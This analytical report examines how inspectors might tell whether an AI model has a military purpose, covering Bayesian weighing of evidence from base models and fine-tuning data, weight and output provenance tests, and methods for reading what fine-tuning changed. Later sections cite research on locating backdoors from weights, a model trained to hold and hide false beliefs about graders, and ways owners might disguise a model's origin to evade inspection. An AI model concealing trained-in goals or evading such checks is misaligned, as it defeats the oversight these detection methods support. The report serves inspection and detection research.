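A high score on a test of military knowledge is useful evidence that a civilian model has been converted only if ordinary civilian models do badly on the test, and they often do well. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) introduced a test of whether models follow military rules, for example on when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Twenty general models averaged between 81.1 and 95.4 per cent, and eleven of them scored above 93. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reached 88.7. A model fine-tuned for an army could hardly stand out on such a test, so a high score would not show that a model was military.

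These tests mostly ask for answers already written down in doctrine, regulations or an exam key, but a commander deciding whether to cross a river has no answer key. To find out whether a model helps with such decisions, an army would have to run exercises in which some staffs use it and others don't, and compare their plans, speed and mistakes. None of these projects reports such a trial. Haver, whose survey of the Chinese evidence is the broadest, concludes that the effectiveness of generative AI in PLA intelligence work remains unclear and that inaccurate output could make decisions worse.

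Part of Hickey's argument about cheap conversion therefore remains untested. The claim that fine-tuning is cheap is well supported. An Army team did it with a few hundred dollars of computing, and similar projects are common in both countries. But Hickey's ratio compares civilian progress with the military improvement it brings, and nobody has measured that improvement. The benefits developers can demonstrate are conveniences, such as a model that understands jargon, answers questions about war and runs on a closed network. These could save a headquarters a lot of time without changing the outcome of a battle.

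Outsiders learned of each of these models because the people involved published a paper, filed a patent or invited a journalist to a demonstration. Nobody found one by examining a model and tracing its origin. The known cases are therefore a minimum and probably lean towards modest projects that their makers were willing to show.

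## Why fine-tuning data reveals more about purpose than the base model does

The developers of ChatBIT and TRACLM stated what their models were for. When developers say nothing, or insist that a model is civilian, an inspector has to infer its purpose from evidence such as the base model and the fine-tuning data. Hickey prefers the fine-tuning data because pre-training data is usually larger and more general. That reason is incomplete, since even a very general dataset would reveal a military purpose if only armies used it. A base model or dataset indicates purpose only to the extent that military and civilian developers choose different ones.

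### What makes a piece of evidence useful

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article that the CIA released in 1994, describes an experiment with a formal way of weighing evidence. The analyst compares two hypotheses, such as war and no war, and starts with the odds of one against the other. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how likely it would be to appear if each hypothesis were true. Dividing one estimate by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds:

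new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border. If such a move is twice as likely before a war as at other times, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. If the same troops exercised there every autumn, even an alarming report of their arrival in autumn would have a ratio close to 1 and would barely change the odds.

The choice of base model is weak evidence of whether a converted model has a military or civilian purpose, because both kinds of developer pick from the same short list of general models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, all of which also serve civilian customers. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, question answering, document writing, flight-path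 analysis and image comparison, most of which an airline could also use.

Developers choose fine-tuning data for a particular job, so military and civilian projects are more likely to differ in that data than in the base model. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI systems are set apart by what they learn from data, since their software and hardware are familiar. Armed forces also spend heavily on their own data. In 2024 America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a data-labelling contract worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years. Part of the work supports Maven, a programme that uses AI to analyse images from surveillance sensors.

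### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an inspector believes that 200 of 1,000 AI projects, or 20 per cent, have a military purpose. Each row of the table starts from that 20 per cent and shows what the inspector concludes about a project after learning only one fact about it.

| What the inspector learns | Military projects that fit | Civilian projects that fit | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a military purpose |
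|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 1 | 20% |
| It started from a general open-weight model | 160 of 200 (80%) | 600 of 800 (75%) | 1.07 | 21% |
| Its fine-tuning data includes labelled images of armoured vehicles | 120 of 200 (60%) | 8 of 800 (1%) | 60 | 94% |
| Its owner, who could be hiding another dataset, shows a clean one | 180 of 200 (90%) | 792 of 800 (99%) | 0.91 | 18.5% |

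A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying those odds by 60 gives 15 to 1, or 94 per cent. The base model fits 760 projects, of which 160 are military, so learning about it raises the inspector's probability only from 20 to 21 per cent.

The result for armoured vehicles depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure for civilian projects. If 10 per cent of them had such images, the ratio would fall to 6 and the probability to 60 per cent.

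In radar research the civilian share may be higher still. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed images at night and through cloud. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies on recognising objects in these images rely on MSTAR, a public American dataset from the 1990s that shows ten types of military vehicle. Researchers use it as a standard example dataset. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), for instance, uses it to study whether networks recognise the vehicle or just the ground around it. If 60 per cent of military radar projects and 50 per cent of civilian ones held MSTAR, finding it in a project would raise the inspector's probability that the project is military from 20 to only 23 per cent.

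Zlotnick calls "civilian" a catch-all hypothesis, one that covers several different possibilities. Once an inspector knows that the project belongs to a radar laboratory, they have to ask what share of civilian radar laboratories hold such images, rather than what share of all civilian projects do.

Zlotnick also warns against treating related evidence as independent. A project that has a folder of tanks or a folder of armoured personnel carriers will usually have both, so finding the second adds little. An inspector who multiplied the odds by 60 for each folder might arrive at a probability of 99.9 per cent, which would be too high.

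The evidence may also be false. Suppose the inspector has only an informant's word that the images exist, and the informant would invent them 5 per cent of the time when there were none. The ratio then drops from 60 to about 10, and the probability from 94 to 72 per cent. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to judge a report's accuracy by what they already believe. In 1962 some analysts doubted Cuban refugees who described missiles near Havana because they doubted that the Soviet Union would send any.

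### Why innocent data proves little

The clean dataset in the example lowers the probability by only 1.5 percentage points because the owner decides what to show. Of the 120 military projects with images of armoured vehicles, 100 hid those images. Civilian owners show clean datasets too, so a clean dataset does little to distinguish military projects from civilian ones.

Even an inspector who was certain of having seen all the data could not rule out a military purpose. A dataset without armoured vehicles would then fit 80 military projects and 792 civilian ones, so the probability of a military purpose would still be 9 per cent. Armies want models for many jobs that have nothing to do with tanks. The PLA unit that trained a model to summarise computer code probably used summaries of ordinary code, which would not look military.

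Data with military uses can also look civilian. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building a dataset of 194,324 aerial radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. They made it for research on automatic target recognition, and they list both civilian and military uses, from disaster assessment to reconnaissance. Networks trained on these images got much better at recognising vehicles and aircraft in other datasets, even with only five examples of each type to learn from. A military developer could therefore do most of the training on images of cars and need very few images of tanks.

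Mixing military data with general data makes concealment easier still, even when nobody intends it. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, fine-tuned a military language model on 255,000 questions and answers about defence, mixed with 939,000 general examples so that the model would keep its general skills. Only 21 per cent of the data in that stage was therefore about defence. If the owner chose which examples to show, an inspector could read hundreds of thousands without finding one about defence. An inspector who picked ten at random would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a later stage, only about 6.5 per cent of the data was about defence, so a random sample of ten would include none of it half the time, but a sample of fifty would include at least one defence example 97 per cent of the time.

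Sometimes the developer never holds the training data. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine has collected millions of battlefield images of tanks, artillery, aircraft and infantry on a platform called Avengers AI Labs. These images would be about the strongest evidence of military purpose that training data can provide. But *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) says that up to 12 British defence companies will train their models inside Ukraine's protected system, and that the images will not leave it. A search of a company's own computers could therefore find no battlefield images, even though the company had trained a model on them.

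### How long a judgement lasts

Zlotnick points out that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time, because governments change their minds. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed these assurances could not have treated them as a permanent promise.

A judgement about a base model goes out of date in the same way, and cheap fine-tuning makes this happen faster. The model's lineage doesn't change, but the conclusion that its owner has a civilian purpose can be outdated within days. TRACLM's third version, for example, took about three days of computing.

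Suppose, for illustration, that an inspector is 95 per cent sure in January that a model is civilian, and that there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the owner converts it. By the following January, the inspector should be only 51 per cent sure. If conversion took three years, the original judgement would still be sound, because an owner who started the day after the inspection could not have finished yet.

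Real conversions also involve collecting data and testing, which take longer than the training run. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they analysed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. None was for a major weapons system, which would take much longer. But a small software project could start and finish unseen between yearly inspections of the base model.

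A clean fine-tuning dataset stops being useful evidence just as quickly, since the owner can use a different one the next day. Incriminating data stays useful longer because somebody had to choose it, often had to pay for it, and can use it again when a better base model comes out. TRACLM's developers changed their base model twice in three versions but kept using Army publications. An owner can still abandon a military project, so an old folder of launcher images does not prove that the work continues.

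### Datasets that could serve either purpose

The worked example used armoured vehicles because few people outside the military need to recognise them. Many datasets are much harder to interpret.

A satellite picture of a harbour could help a model count cargo ships or warships, so the labels reveal more than the picture does. "Launch pad" is much stronger evidence than "building". But labels can be ambiguous too. Probasco and colleagues note that the Chinese term for "target detection" in some PLA requests may refer to ordinary object detection. Marine requests are similarly ambiguous, because tracking migrating fish overlaps with detecting undersea vehicles, and mapping the seabed can help environmental researchers, miners or a navy. They consider it difficult or impossible to tell research, safety and military uses apart from the requests alone, and assume a military or security use because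 the PLA is the one asking, but an inspector with an anonymous dataset can't make that inference.

Trauma medicine raises the same difficulty. Hickey suggests that a model for medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort casualties on a battlefield, and FitzGerald and colleagues included combat medicine in EdgeRunner's tests. A question about stopping heavy bleeding could come from an ambulance course, but one about treating a casualty under fire probably came from an army. A few such details, or a field manual among the source documents, would be better evidence of military purpose than thousands of general questions about wounds.

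The same examples of software flaws can teach a model to repair a program or break into it. OpenAI used hacking exercises on gpt-oss for safety research, and O'Brien and colleagues used documents on biological threats for the same purpose. Either set of material would look incriminating on an unknown person's laptop.

The starting probability matters a great deal here. If only 1 per cent of the people who might hold such data meant harm, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 60 would raise the probability of harmful intent to only 38 per cent. The true ratio is probably much lower than 60, because safety researchers collect the most dangerous-looking material they can responsibly handle.

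Fine-tuning data for defensive military work may correctly reveal a military purpose and still mislead a rival about intentions. Probasco and colleagues observe that an algorithm for detecting unusual changes in a satellite's orbit is useful for both attack and defence in space. They also found PLA requests for systems that make deepfakes and for systems that detect them, and developers of either kind need a collection of faked images and videos.

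Hickey's best example of a visibly defensive system is clear because of its hardware. By Hickey's account, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan in 2009 to deploy the Aegis missile-defence system in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles. A dataset of missile tracks could not have given that reassurance, because it could have been meant for shooting down Iranian missiles, shooting down Russian ones, or studying how to get past someone else's defences.

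### Who wrote the data and who used it

Both EdgeRunner and SALUTE trained on questions and answers that language models had written from source documents. Such synthetic data can be as clearly military as text written by an officer, because its subject comes from the documents. But it makes deception easier, because an owner can have an open-weight model write an innocent dataset to show inspectors. Inspectors should therefore expect more military projects to have such a dataset ready, so seeing one is even weaker evidence that a project is civilian.

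The developer's instructions to the writing model may reveal more about purpose than the records themselves. In SALUTE, a program assigned each passage to one of eight tasks. Some are neutral, such as explaining a process, but one covers military implications, "strategic signals" and operational effects. Someone who found that list could recognize the military purpose after reading few, if any, of the 255,000 answers.

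Attribution is harder when several people have fine-tuned a model in turn, because each dataset has to be matched to the person who chose it before it can count as evidence of anyone's purpose. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds many generations of derivatives, including 146 descendants of one IBM model. A stranger might remove a model's refusals by training it on harmful answers, then post the result online. A hospital might download that version because the original kept refusing to discuss overdoses, and fine-tune it on medical notes. The harmful answers are evidence about the stranger, and the hospital's decision to start from an uncensored model is much weaker evidence about the hospital. An army could also download a vehicle detector that somebody else had trained, and never possess any pictures of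 tanks itself.

Fine-tuning data can also make a model's purpose obvious without identifying its developer. Park and colleagues built their corpus from 8,119 public American documents, mainly military doctrine. Their base model was Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An investigator might guess that the developers were American from the data alone, or Chinese from the base model alone. They are South Korean, from two universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems. The doctrine is strong evidence of an interest in defence, but it reveals little about the developers' country because anyone can download it.

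Shared military data creates the same uncertainty. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a dataset with more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, available to NATO and Ukrainian users. Finding this footage in a fine-tuning set would be good evidence of military work, but the set could belong to any of dozens of countries.

### When the base model does reveal purpose

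Hickey says pre-training data will "typically" be more general, but some developers pre-train on specialised data. *SAMBA* (2026) describes a model that its developers designed for target recognition and trained first on ordinary photographs, then on a large collection of unlabelled radar images. They tested it on MSTAR's military vehicles, as well as on ships and aircraft. A project that started from this model would more likely be military than one that started from a general image model, though researchers also use specialised models like it.

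A developer who wanted to avoid suspicion could often choose a general base model without losing much accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared SARATR-X, which their group had pre-trained on radar images, with ConvNeXt, a general image network. In their standard test, SARATR-X recognised 96.4 per cent of the vehicles and ConvNeXt 96.0. Both did badly when trained on vehicles in open ground and tested on vehicles in cities, factories and woods, where SARATR-X scored 19.5 per cent and ConvNeXt 16.5. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found ConvNeXt ahead by 6 points in the same kind of test. That comparison used a single fine-tuning method and no search for better settings.

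The general base model still needs fine-tuning, however. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) found that DINOv2, a strong general image model that had not been trained on radar images, was unusable for the researchers' recognition task without further training. Training it on radar images made it a promising base. The evidence of a special purpose was therefore in the fine-tuning data rather than the pre-training data, as Hickey's argument would predict.

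Omissions from the pre-training data can also be evidence of a developer's purpose. The gap in Evo 2's virus data is evidence that its makers wanted to prevent misuse, but it isn't evidence of the purpose of a stranger who later downloads the model and fine-tunes it on the missing data.

Khlaaf and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, that general pre-training data is itself a military danger. It often contains personal information that companies gathered for advertising or scraped from the internet, which an armed force could use for surveillance or for choosing targets. They suggest keeping personal data out of commercial models. If they are right, a model can have military value before anyone fine-tunes it. But this doesn't help an inspector judge the model's purpose, because the models civilians use contain the same personal information.

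The choice between two general models can also give some evidence of purpose. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. These counts alone don't show that a Chinese project built on DeepSeek is probably military, because the likelihood ratio also depends on civilian customers. If they preferred DeepSeek just as strongly, the ratio would be 1.

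The Oxford study of deepfakes provides real data for estimating one such ratio. Deepfake models made up about 13 per cent of its sample and 29 per cent of the Flux versions, so learning that a model came from Flux multiplied the odds by about 2.7. That ratio would raise the inspector's estimate in the worked example from 20 to 40 per cent, a far larger change than the general base model produced and a far smaller one than the armoured vehicles did. Nobody has made a similar count for military fine-tuning data, so the ratio of 60 remains a guess.

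## What can be learned from the model itself

An investigator may get hold of a finished model without its fine-tuning data, for example if soldiers recover the model from a captured drone or an insider leaks it. An investigator who has the weights can compare them with those of public models, but one who can only send questions to a chatbot has to work from its answers.

In either case it makes sense to identify the base model first, because most ways of finding out what fine-tuning changed involve comparing the model with its base.

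### Matching the weights

A model's weights start as random numbers before pre-training. Training changes them gradually, so two models that started with different numbers will still differ in detail even if they learn from the same text. Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only a little.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. Each layer of a Llama-type model contains thousands of small computing units, each with its own row of weights. In two unrelated models, unit 57 of one has no more in common with unit 57 of the other than with unit 3,012. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 57 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 57 of its base. The test pairs every unit in one model with a close match in the other, then measures how closely the positions of the paired units agree.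 It reports a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated.

An investigator can use the p-value to set the rate of false alarms. If they call two models related only when the p-value is below one in a million, they will wrongly link about one in a million unrelated pairs.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models of the same design, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, about 5,000 times as many as in the military chatbot example. The test still matched it to Llama 2. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test correctly found no relation between them.

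This kind of test could settle the disagreement over ChatBIT's base model. The 7-billion-weight versions of the first LLaMA and Llama 2 have the same design but tested as unrelated, so ChatBIT's weights should match only one of the two families.

The test detects shared ancestry but doesn't show which model came first. ChatBIT and Vicuna-13B both came from the same Meta model, so they would match even though neither came from the other. An investigator would need release dates or other evidence to establish the order.

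A developer could defeat this first test by rearranging the weights without changing the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares how the models' units respond to text and also works on models of different designs. It gave values near zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. On 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. However, the second test has no mathematical guarantee.

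It also seems difficult to make a model look like somebody else's by fine-tuning alone. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint calculated from a model's weights. Llama 2's fingerprint stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning heavy enough to spoil the model's performance. The result was similar when the fine-tuning was meant to imitate Qwen2.5, an unrelated Chinese model.

A LoRA adapter stored as a separate file is harder to trace because it contains none of the base model's weights. Its dimensions can still rule out some base models, since an adapter made for matrices with 5,120 columns won't fit a model whose matrices are a different size.

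### Matching the answers

Without the weights, an investigator can check whether a suspect model tends to respond like a possible base model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same random pieces of text to both models and compared only the next token each produced. They avoided text such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

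Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the share of matching tokens is weak evidence by itself that two models are related. Nikolić and colleagues used other pre-trained models as controls and measured how often the suspect agreed with each. They declared a match only if the suspect agreed significantly more often with the candidate than with any control.

The test was tried on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion weights. With 3,000 pieces of text, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real matches, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it declared were correct. With more text, it found more of the real matches but also declared more false ones, because it began to pick up weak similarities between models with no common origin. If the investigator already suspected one particular base model, nearly all the declared matches were correct.

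The accuracy of the test depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, 55 per cent of the declared matches were correct in a collection of general models, and under 10 per cent in a more varied collection. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models may give similar answers because they share a subject. Two military models trained on the same field manuals might too, so the controls should include other military models, which an investigator may not have.

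The error rate also depends on what proportion of the models tested came from another model. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 did. An investigator who screened thousands of mostly unrelated models would find a higher proportion of false alarms among the matches, just as a low starting probability weakened the evidence in the inspector's example.

Carefully designed prompts seem to identify related models better than random text does. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned or compressed. It reports AUC scores between 0.94 and 0.99, with false alarms at or near zero. AUC is the probability that a test ranks a related model above an unrelated one, so random guessing scores 0.5. These results come from only two base models, which is a small sample.

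Nikolić and colleagues did not study developers who deliberately disguise a model. *Stemma* (2026), which describes another test based on a model's answers, also assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it. Some research groups study how to hide a model's origin. If the owner has a reason to hide it, failing to find a match is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

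An investigator who has both models can subtract the base from the fine-tuned version. The simplest way is to subtract the weights:

Δ*W* = *W*′ − *W*

If the developer used LoRA, this difference is the correction *BA* described earlier. It is still a great many small numbers, and the hard part is turning them into something a person can read.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a program that calculates which tokens the change in each layer favours most, without running text through the original or the fine-tuned model. In one example, the resulting list shows that fine-tuning has raised the score for "invalid" where the model is about to write "test" at the end of a computer's network name. The list doesn't show what the training data was or how large the change was, but an investigator can use it to decide where to look.

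Other methods run text through both models and compare their internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 random pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded activity in the middle layer over the first five tokens, subtracted the base model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences. If a model was fine-tuned on thousands of documents about baking, this average tends to point towards baking even when the text is about football.

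They read the average in two ways, by translating it into the closest tokens, such as "culinary", and by adding an exaggerated version of it to the model's activity while the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model altered in the second way began writing about coffee for cat lovers. Its preference for cats came from training data that contained only number sequences. An inspector reading that data would have found nothing about cats, so the finished model can sometimes reveal more than the data does.

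To measure how useful this was, the team gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or play a guessing game.

| What GPT-5 had | Identified at least the general aim | Also identified specific details |
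|---|---|---|
| The activity differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| No activity differences and 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

Researchers had made these models for experiments, using training examples that were all on the same narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. More realistic training for a specialist field left a partial trace.

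### When the data is mixed

Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with varying amounts of general web text. Even one part web text to ten parts documents made the traces noticeably weaker. With equal parts, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than the level for naming the general topic.

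Their explanation is that a model trained only on cakes can reduce its error by always favouring cakes. If half the examples are about other things, favouring cakes increases the error on those examples, so the model has to learn when cakes are relevant. Mixing in other examples also made the models learn the false facts less well, and this effect was largest in a small Llama model.

Many military developers mix their data anyway, including those of TRACLM and SALUTE. Their mixtures consist of questions and answers rather than web text, so the results may not carry over exactly. But a working military model will probably be harder for an investigator to interpret than the models in these experiments, even if its developers didn't try to conceal anything.

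Newer methods handle mixed data better. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the model gives every possible next token before and after fine-tuning. A program runs both versions on about 1,000 ordinary texts, records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and finds which tokens come up most often. This found more relevant tokens than Minder's method in every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. GPT-5 also did better with the new method's token lists. Minder and Dumas worked on both methods, so the comparison does not come from a rival team.

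A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders of AI answers prefer, and then trained it to hide them. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. One token was "chocolate", which matched the belief that graders reward recipes for including chocolate.

The team already had the list of beliefs when it looked for matches. An investigator who saw only the word "chocolate" would have a good lead but would still have to work out the rule. The choice of text also mattered, since Spanish and multilingual texts brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. Someone who suspects a military purpose should therefore probably include military texts in the languages the owner is likely to use.

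It's also possible to recover exact details. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, amplify the difference between the models while text is being generated. They score each possible next token as follows:

score = (1 + β) log *P*(fine-tuned model) − β log *P*(base model)

The usual setting is β = 1. A token that is likely under both models gains little, while one that is likely only under the fine-tuned model gains a lot. The program generates text from an empty prompt or a generic word such as "The". For 16 of 20 models, the output contained enough to recover at least two specific facts from the training documents, such as drug names or vote counts. On small models this took about 17 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for Minder's method.

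Three of the four weaker results came from the largest, 32-billion-weight model, although other settings improved its average. The method also worked on models fine-tuned on real reasoning exercises, including a mixture of four datasets. These datasets were still narrow, and Brzozowski and colleagues leave a systematic study of naturally occurring text for later.

These techniques have no simple ranking because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, researchers have tested weight-subtracting and activity-subtracting methods on different tasks and scored them differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, adds that it can be hard to show that a feature of the fine-tuned model came from the fine-tuning.

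### Reconstructing the data

A list of revealing words contains much less information than the dataset itself. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to approximate the dataset by searching a public collection of text for documents that could have produced the change in the weights.

For each document *x*, their program calculates *g*(*x*), the direction in which training on that document would push the base model's weights. It then compares this with the direction in which the weights really moved:

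match(*x*) = *g*(*x*) · (fine-tuned weights − base weights)

The program selects documents one at a time so that their combined effect moves the model in the right direction. Taking only the best individual matches would give many near-identical documents. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model also supplies the labels.

To check the result, the team trained a fresh copy of the base model on 1,000 selected documents. The table gives the copy's accuracy on three tasks when the program could select only from Wikipedia passages.

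| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 topics | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The selected passages were useful substitutes for the real data but didn't closely resemble it. On a measure of the distance between two sets of text, the passages selected for the news task scored 1.07 and random ones scored 1.11. The real documents would have scored about 0.69. An investigator could show a court that the selected passages could have had a similar effect, but that isn't evidence that the owner ever possessed them.

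The method also depends heavily on the collection of documents it searches. When the program could choose only from film reviews, accuracy on the news task was 36 per cent. When the collection included the real training documents, results improved as their share increased. This might help with a model like TRACLM, since its developers used unclassified Army publications that an investigator could include. It would be little help with a model trained on secret reports. Morris and colleagues also assume that the investigator has the base model and knows some details of the training.

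Other researchers have tried to estimate properties of the dataset without recovering any of it. *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of each kind of data went into a fine-tuning mixture. Its average error was 0.046 for BERT, an older Google language model, and 0.104 for the smallest version of GPT-2. If 10% of a model's data were about defence, an error of ten percentage points could put the estimate at zero or 20%.

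*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many pictures someone used to fine-tune an image model, based on the size of the numbers in the LoRA adapter. Across a collection drawn from more than 2,000 adapters, the average error was 0.36 pictures. People typically make such adapters, including the deepfake models on Civitai, from a small set of pictures, so the method may not work for a text dataset with 100,000 records. The number of examples is also weak evidence of their subject.

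### Models trained on another model's outputs

Comparing weights cannot identify the teacher of a distilled model. The student is trained on text from the teacher but receives none of its weights, and Zhu and colleagues' tests classify the two as independent. If someone captured the PLA unit's code summariser, a weight test might identify the Chinese model the unit started from, but it would not reveal that GPT-3.5 had generated the training data.

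The student's behaviour may still contain clues to its teacher. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes two measures. One is how closely a model's answers resemble those of a possible teacher. The other is whether the model contradicts itself about its identity when given prompts generated by a jailbreaking program. It might do so because a student may copy what its teacher said about its own identity.

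If a chatbot says OpenAI made it, that is only weak evidence that it was distilled from an OpenAI model. The web is full of conversations with ChatGPT, so a model could learn that answer during ordinary pre-training. A developer could also fine-tune a model to give any name. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used hostile prompts to question a range of models and found most of them inconsistent about their identity to some extent. If most models can give the wrong name when prompted this way, a distilled model is probably not much more likely to do so than one that wasn't distilled.

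Watermarks can provide much stronger evidence. A watermark in generated text is a slight preference for certain words, set by a secret key. Readers don't notice it, but someone with the key can detect it statistically. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, which can show with high confidence that it was trained on that text. Without a watermark, detection was difficult in the most realistic conditions. The method helps only if the teacher model's text was watermarked before the student's developer collected it, and a developer who runs an open-weight teacher privately can leave the watermark out.

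An investigator who already suspects a particular dataset can check for it. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether particular questions were among those used for distillation. On one public dataset, its method had an AUC of 0.855, while five older methods scored between 0.43 and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. A match would link the model to the dataset, but the investigator would still have to find out which teacher model wrote the answers.

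Brzozowski and colleagues' method repeatedly produced the name of a fictional expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, from models fine-tuned on subjects as different as drug approval and Roman concrete. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and reused the character, whose name appeared in between 25 and 56 per cent of the documents in four of the five datasets. The fine-tuned models therefore carried a trace of the model that wrote their training data, and an outsider could find it. Military models trained on machine-written text, such as EdgeRunner's, might contain similar traces.

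Names like this can mislead, however. In the fifth dataset, about cakes, Dr Rodriguez appeared in 0.5 per cent of the documents but 49 per cent of the generated texts, so a name's frequency in generated text is a poor guide to what was in the data. Brzozowski and colleagues also report that 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research archive on the web, list such invented experts as authors. A model could have learned a name there without any contact with Claude.

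The company that runs the teacher model may have better evidence than anyone examining the student model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) notes that major AI providers have deployed systems to detect distillation. A provider's records can show which accounts collected large numbers of answers, as in Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese firms.

### Identifying the developer

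None of these methods identifies the person or organisation that fine-tuned a model. Zhu and colleagues' test showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model, came from Meta's Llama 2, but not that it belonged to the French company Mistral AI. Anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further, and the training calculations don't depend on who runs them. With SALUTE, these methods might recover both the Chinese base model and the American doctrine from the weights without identifying its South Korean developers.

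Lineage is better evidence of who made a model when few people had access to the base model. If a captured model descended from one that an air force kept on a classified network, its developer was probably someone inside that air force or someone who had stolen the base model from it. But an investigator would need a copy of the secret model to detect the link. The air force could run the comparison itself, but other countries would then have to decide whether to believe the result.

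Details recovered from the training data could also point to an organisation. An internal form number or the name of an unannounced exercise would be much more useful than a general term such as "artillery". But the developer might have taken the documents from someone else or planted the details to shift the blame.

The rest has to come from ordinary intelligence work. Investigators would want to know who owned the computer that held the model, which account uploaded it, who rented the chips, and who was paid to label the data. Messages, contracts and witnesses could connect those people to a government or show that they were acting alone. Investigators need similar evidence to establish the model's purpose. If soldiers found a launcher detector in a drone's guidance computer, the drone would show what the model was for, and the search for the drone's owner would best start with its parts,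 radio links and flight path.

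## Military use without fine-tuning

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version shows what fine-tuning changed. If an army uses a civilian model as its developer released it, the difference is zero and there is no fine-tuning dataset to inspect. This is the most serious objection to relying on fine-tuning data as evidence. It has grown stronger since Hickey wrote in 2024, because general models can now do more military work without special training.

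### Supplying what the model lacks

The simplest substitute for training is to put instructions in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. The general chatbot that misread the Army's "Class III" and "Class V" would probably have needed only one sentence explaining that they mean fuel and ammunition, with no change to its weights.

The Army publications behind TRACLM came to over 80 million tokens, far too many to send with every question. Developers can instead keep such documents in a searchable collection. When someone asks about resupplying a brigade, a program finds the few most relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If a regulation changes, the staff replace a file. Supplying text in the prompt can make up for large gaps in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when given summaries of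 them.

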